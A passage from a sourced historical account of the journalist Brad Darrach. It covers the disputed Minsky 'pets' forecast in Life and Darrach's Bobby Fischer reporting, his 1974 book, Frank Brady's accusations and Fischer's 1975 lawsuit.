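Darrach's report that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years" is doubtful for a different reason, because he names none of them. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence gives a better idea of opinion in the field. Only 27 percent expected computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, while 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said more than 50. Anyone who said 15 years was therefore in a fairly small minority. Even I. J. Good, one of the most enthusiastic forecasters of the time, predicted in a 1970 publication that his ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. Darrach may have talked to optimists, but he gives readers the impression that the field's pessimists expected the machine in 1985.

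*This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019) attributes the idea about pets to Ed Fredkin, who was also at MIT then. McCorduck recalls that more than forty years earlier he had expected mature artificial intelligences to find humans dull and perhaps keep us as pets. Minsky may have repeated a joke that was going around MIT, or Darrach may have heard it from somebody else and attributed it to Minsky because he was the most famous man in the article. McCorduck's date is too vague to show whether Fredkin said it before Life printed it.

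Researchers' reactions to the article as a whole range from fury to mild amusement. McCorduck writes that the artificial intelligence community felt it was the victim of "outright lies". More than forty years later, when no one's funding was at stake, Hart remarked that Darrach seemed to hyperventilate a bit, but he was commenting only on Darrach's tone.

### How later writers use the forecast

Online histories of AI still repeat the forecast, sometimes without mentioning the dispute. *Intelligence is not Artificial*, an undated online work, lists it in a timeline of the field as something Minsky said to Life, next to other overconfident predictions, and its entry includes no denial. *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on the website AIWS.net, has a more careful headline that says only that Life quoted Minsky, but it describes the article as being about "Shakey the Dog".

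American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* is dated August 2026 on the magazine's website, though the text must be from around 2000. It quotes Minsky's real 1967 statement and then has him add, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This version adds a ten-year deadline to the pets remark in Life and changes it to say that people won't even be kept as pets.

Writers like the Life version because it has a date, was wrong, and is funny. Minsky's 1967 statement also proved too optimistic, and he published it under his own name, so writers can cite it as an example of early overconfidence without relying on Darrach.

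## The Bobby Fischer book and the lawsuit over it

Eight months after "Meet Shaky", Life published Darrach's first article about Bobby Fischer, an American chess grandmaster who was trying to qualify for a world championship match. Fischer had just beaten Mark Taimanov of the Soviet Union 6–0 and was about to beat Bent Larsen of Denmark by the same score. Soviet players had held the title since 1948, so the story interested many people who didn't care about chess.

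*LIFE Magazine and Chess* (Wall, 2020) lists six articles on chess by Darrach between July 1971 and September 1972. For the second he went to Buenos Aires, where Fischer beat the former champion Tigran Petrosian, and Life put Fischer on the cover. The third was about Fischer's training at Grossinger's, a Catskills resort, where he boxed, skipped rope and swam under water to build up his lungs. Life then sent Darrach to Reykjavik, Iceland, for Fischer's match against the champion, Boris Spassky.

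Darrach's first article from the match, "Bobby is not a nasty kid", came out two weeks after a Life editorial complained that Fischer's antics almost made one want Spassky to win, so he was evidently not just following his editors' line. He also got what Wall describes as the only interview Spassky gave a Western correspondent during the match.

His access to Fischer was better still. Lubomir Kavalek, a grandmaster who helped Fischer analyse unfinished games, told the chess historian Edward Winter that he knew of only three other people who had daily contact with Fischer away from the playing hall. They were Fischer's official assistant, William Lombardy; Fred Cramer of the US Chess Federation; and Darrach, the only reporter on the list. Kavalek later admitted that he hadn't been thinking of Fischer's Icelandic companion Sæmundur Pálsson, so the list is incomplete.

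### The day Fischer missed the plane

In July 1973 Playboy published Darrach's long account of June 29, 1972, now online at The Stacks Reader as *The Day Bobby Blew It*. Fischer was in New York, the first game was three days away, and he had failed to board a plane to Iceland five nights in a row. His lawyer, Andrew Davis, recruited helpers to get him to Kennedy Airport without making him feel pushed. They included Anthony Saidy, a doctor and strong chess player; the businessmen Herb Hochstetter and Robert Hallowell; and Morris Dubinsky, a limousine driver who had never heard of Fischer.

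They got Fischer to the airport. While he was buying a digital clock, they sent his luggage ahead to the plane, and he was so angry that the airline's managers had to bring it back. Around midnight a 12-year-old boy found him in the coffee shop and fetched the reporters. Fischer ran out of the terminal and across a car park in a downpour, with Hallowell, who weighed 250 pounds, struggling behind him. They ended up at a Howard Johnson's motel, where Fischer gave Davis a list of four demands, and Davis flew to Iceland without him.

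Davis thought Fischer was afraid, though he couldn't tell of what. Darrach writes at length about the money, but ends up closer to Davis's view than to that of most reporters in Reykjavik, who thought Fischer was holding out for money. The negotiations support Davis's view. Fischer wanted 30 percent of the ticket sales, so Davis proposed to the Icelanders that the players should get everything above $250,000. Selling 1,500 seats at five dollars for 20 games would bring in only $150,000, so the players would have got nothing. Davis hoped Fischer would see the deal as a victory and get on the plane. The Icelanders refused, and by then Fischer was finding other reasons not to go.

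Darrach acknowledges that he was in Reykjavik, 2,600 miles away, when all this happened, and he often names the person who told him about a scene, with phrases such as "Hallowell told me". Three days earlier, he had telephoned Fischer in California. Fischer asked cheerfully about the weather and the playing hall, then called Spassky's assistant Yefim Geller stupid. A woman on the line repeated the words, imitating his Brooklyn accent, and Fischer began shouting about spies. Darrach treats the outburst as a sign of how easily Fischer could panic, although someone was in fact listening to the call.

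Darrach goes beyond his sources when he writes from inside Fischer's head. In the opening scene, Fischer hears a knock at his door and doesn't want to think about the flight. Fischer may have told Darrach this later in Reykjavik, but Darrach doesn't say so. When Fischer runs from the terminal, he hears a big man pounding after him, looks back and sees that it is Hallowell. The details of the chase almost certainly came from Hallowell, and Darrach seems to have rewritten Hallowell's memory of it from Fischer's point of view.

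Stein and Day of New York published *Bobby Fischer vs. the Rest of the World* in 1974. In it, Darrach recounts in chronological order what it took to get Fischer to play. A chess blogger who admires the book points out in *Hatchet Job* (Chess for All Ages, 2022) that it is neither a biography nor a book about the games. Darrach also reused material from Life, including an anecdote that the blogger found again in chapter nine, where Darrach makes clear that he was present.

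### Did Darrach invent the New York scenes?

Frank Brady, Fischer's biographer, attacked the book in the British magazine CHESS in September 1977. Winter (2010) quotes his main points in *Edward Winter's Chess Explorations (52)*. Brady objected that Darrach printed long conversations from New York as though he had heard them, when Darrach was already in Iceland. Brady concluded that most of this material was "just an exercise of his imagination".

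Brady was right about where Darrach was, but Darrach had told Playboy's readers the same thing four years earlier. Brady's conclusion doesn't follow, because Darrach had asked the people who were there. In his acknowledgments he writes of "hundreds of interviews that took up hundreds of hours" and thanks Davis, Hallowell, Hochstetter, Dubinsky, the Saidy family, the two airline managers and Brady himself. He also thanks Gudmundur Thorarinsson, the head of the Icelandic Chess Federation, so he could have heard about Davis's calls to Iceland from both Davis and Thorarinsson.

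The interviews also took place fairly soon after the events. Playboy published the article about a year after them, so the memories were much fresher than those behind the Monroe cover story. Darrach was also more honest with his readers than he had probably been about Shakey, since he didn't write as if he had been in the limousine.

The dialogue is reconstructed, and Brady had no good reason to call it imaginary, but the exact words aren't reliable. Darrach's witnesses were exhausted, and some of them told the story as comedy. Hochstetter compared the evening to a Mack Sennett film and told Darrach that steam had shot out of Dubinsky's ears. The witnesses had also spent two days trying and failing to move Fischer, so they had reason to remember him at his worst. Darrach doesn't give Fischer's own version of the night, which is the one readers most need.

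### Scenes that other evidence can test

One claim in the Playboy article holds up well. Darrach writes that Paul Marshall, a lawyer who had worked for Fischer, arranged for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to telephone Fischer and ask him to play. Ian Tregillis, a correspondent of Winter's, looked for records of this. An archivist found no transcript of the call, but there is one of Kissinger talking to the broadcaster David Frost on the morning of July 3, 1972, hours before Fischer's flight. In it Kissinger says "I'll do it", apparently meaning that he would call Fischer. Marshall was Frost's lawyer, which would explain Frost's involvement. Darrach could hardly have seen that transcript in 1973, so he probably got the story right through his interviews.

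The book's scene about Lombardy is harder to judge. Play in the 13th game had stopped for the night, and Fischer and his assistants were analysing the position. In Darrach's version, Lombardy sneezes at dinner and Fischer makes a fuss about catching a cold. Half an hour later, Lombardy finds Kavalek in his place at the board, and Fischer tells Lombardy to go and analyse somewhere else. After Lombardy leaves, Fischer calls him "a vicious person".

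Kavalek, who was there, published his own account in 2012. He also describes a sneeze, a remark about the cold and Lombardy's departure, and agrees that he was Fischer's main helper from then on. But in his account Lombardy leaves quietly after some tension between two strong personalities, and the passage Winter quotes has no insult. Darrach thanks Kavalek in the acknowledgments, so Kavalek may well have been his source, and their agreement isn't entirely independent. Lombardy contradicts them both in his memoir, claiming that he and Fischer worked together on all 14 of the match's adjourned games.

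Darrach's account of the first game is less reliable. On his 29th move Fischer took a pawn with his bishop and let Spassky trap it, a mistake that astonished the chess world. Darrach writes, "Spassky jolted like a man hit by a bullet and stared at the board". But another of Winter's correspondents noticed that in NBC's film of the game, Spassky seems to be away from the board when Fischer plays the move. The New York Times's book on the match also mentions a spectator with binoculars who saw a look of incredulity on Spassky's face, so perhaps he reacted when he came back. Even so, Darrach seems to have embellished the reaction.

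### The promise not to write a book

Brady's more serious accusation was that Darrach had promised not to write the book at all. He reported that Darrach had made the promise in two signed documents, which Fischer had, and had repeated it aloud many times. Brady said he had copies of Darrach's letters to Fischer in front of him as he wrote.

Brady was plainly on Fischer's side, but the grandmaster Larry Evans, who was not hostile to the book, said much the same in his newspaper review: Fischer let no other reporter follow him around, and Darrach had first promised not to write a book about him. So Darrach very probably did make a promise and owed much of his access to it.

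The agreement's exact terms are less clear. Brady wrote in 1975 that Darrach had agreed not to write a book "while covering" the match for Life, which could mean he was free to write one afterwards. Fischer said that Darrach could not use information from him in any book without his permission. Under Fischer's version, Darrach could have written up what Davis and Hallowell told him, but not his conversations with Fischer in Reykjavik.

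According to Brady, Darrach had secretly offered a book to New York publishers before he left for Iceland, though Brady didn't name any of them. If that is true, Darrach gave at least some of his assurances in bad faith. Brady also said that Darrach had collected gossip about Fischer's private life that Life didn't want, and that Stein and Day cut much of it. Darrach is not known to have answered any of this. In October 1974 he was giving interviews to promote the book, and Berger reported in *Eccentric Bobby Fischer expected to defend title*, an Associated Press story, that Darrach's friendship with Fischer had become strained when Fischer found out about the book.

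### Fischer sues

In January 1975 Fischer wrote to Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, that he would soon sue over an "incredibly boring book" that was also "the most inaccurate biography ever written". That August a news agency reported that Fischer was demanding $20 million from Darrach, Time-Life International and Stein and Day.

Fischer prepared the complaint without a lawyer. Winter summarises it in Chess Notes from a copy that Brady gave him. The 24-page complaint named 27 defendants and asked for $20 million on each of eight counts. One defendant was Burt Hochberg, the editor of Chess Life & Review, who had called the book "a hatchet job" in print three months earlier. Fischer sued him because the magazine had carried an advertisement for the book in January 1975.

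The libel count was about this advertisement. Fischer claimed that its wording and a drawing made him look grotesque, paranoid, filthy and greedy, and that it had cost him the world championship. He argued that delegates to FIDE, the international chess federation, lost respect for him when they read it. They then voted against the rules he wanted for his title defence, so he didn't play, and FIDE took away his title. He put the damage at $4 million for the match and $16 million for the title. The Associated Press reported in October 1976 that he also alleged misquotations and errors in the book (*Fischer-Karpov match ready to go*, Pomona Progress Bulletin), but Winter's summary of the complaint includes no examples.

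Fischer accused Hochberg, the US Chess Federation and one of its officials of interfering with his agreements with Darrach and Time Inc. by selling the book. None of the eight counts was a claim against Darrach for breaking his promise, though a lawyer would probably have started with that claim.

Judge Matt Byrne dismissed the case in 1977 because Fischer had not drawn up the papers properly. Brady called this a technicality and predicted that Fischer would win on appeal if he hired a lawyer. Winter found no sign of an appeal or of the lawsuits that Brady said other people in the book were considering. No court ruled on whether the book was true or whether Darrach had broken a promise.

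### How readers took the book

Hochberg was answering D. Keith Mano, who had reviewed the book in the New York Times Book Review in October 1974 and concluded that almost all grandmasters were "strange and unpleasant". Hochberg thought Darrach had misled Mano by choosing incidents that showed Fischer at his worst, during the most stressful months of his life. He also complained that Darrach would sacrifice accuracy for a good line, and the account of Spassky and the bullet supports that complaint. His argument that nobody could know Fischer without understanding chess was less convincing, because most of the book is about planes, contracts and luggage.

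Darrach replied in the same newspaper on February 23, 1975. He wrote that the book showed Fischer "as superhuman, subhuman and normally human (whatever that is)" in varying proportions. The Playboy article partly supports this description. In it, Darrach compares Fischer's walk to a hen's and his jaw to a Neanderthal's, but he also blames other reporters for making a "monster" of Fischer and ends by admiring his dignity in defeat.

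Darrach didn't always read Fischer correctly. In the 1974 interview with Berger, he insisted that Fischer would defend his title against the Soviet challenger Anatoly Karpov because his ego wouldn't let him refuse, but Fischer never played Karpov.

In November 1972 Saidy called Darrach one of the few journalists sympathetic to Fischer. But by 1975, according to Brady, he was calling the book a "great work of fiction", and in a 1983 letter to Winter he described it as superior pulp. The blogger at Chess for All Ages cites the 1972 remark in the book's defence, but Saidy was writing about Life, two years before the book existed. Between 1972 and 1975, Darrach had told Playboy's readers that Saidy looked like "a mad dentist in a comic book" and that he encouraged Fischer's worst ideas to keep his friendship, so Saidy had good reason to be angry. He was also present for many of the disputed scenes,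 but his quoted remarks don't identify which ones he thought were false.

Evans was more balanced. He found Darrach "not always fair and not always accurate", but thought the book gave a better picture of Fischer than anything else in print. CHESS was keener, and urged readers to order early because copies were scarce. Its editor, B. H. Wood, later printed Brady's attack under a heading that disowned it, and the magazine added that the facts were "all basically authentic". Winter, who has called the book "scurrilous fiction", reasonably asks how CHESS could have known. But the blogger also has a point when he says Winter's own survey of the dispute doesn't cite a single specific error in the book.

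The book shaped what people thought of Fischer for decades. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan complained in 1992 that it had fixed Fischer in journalists' minds as an idiot savant. Fischer's hateful radio interviews, which began in the late 1990s, made the portrait look less exaggerated, although they can't show that any scene from 1972 is accurate. David Edmonds and John Eidinow relied heavily on Darrach in *Bobby Fischer Goes to War* (2004). In "Checkmate," The American Spectator's review of their book, the critic missed Darrach's "uproarious" version and called it the best psychological portrait of Fischer available. David Halberstam had chosen Darrach's "The Day Bobby Blew It" for *The Best American Sports Writing of the Century* in 1999, though Darrach had been 2,600 miles away for nearly all of the events it describes.
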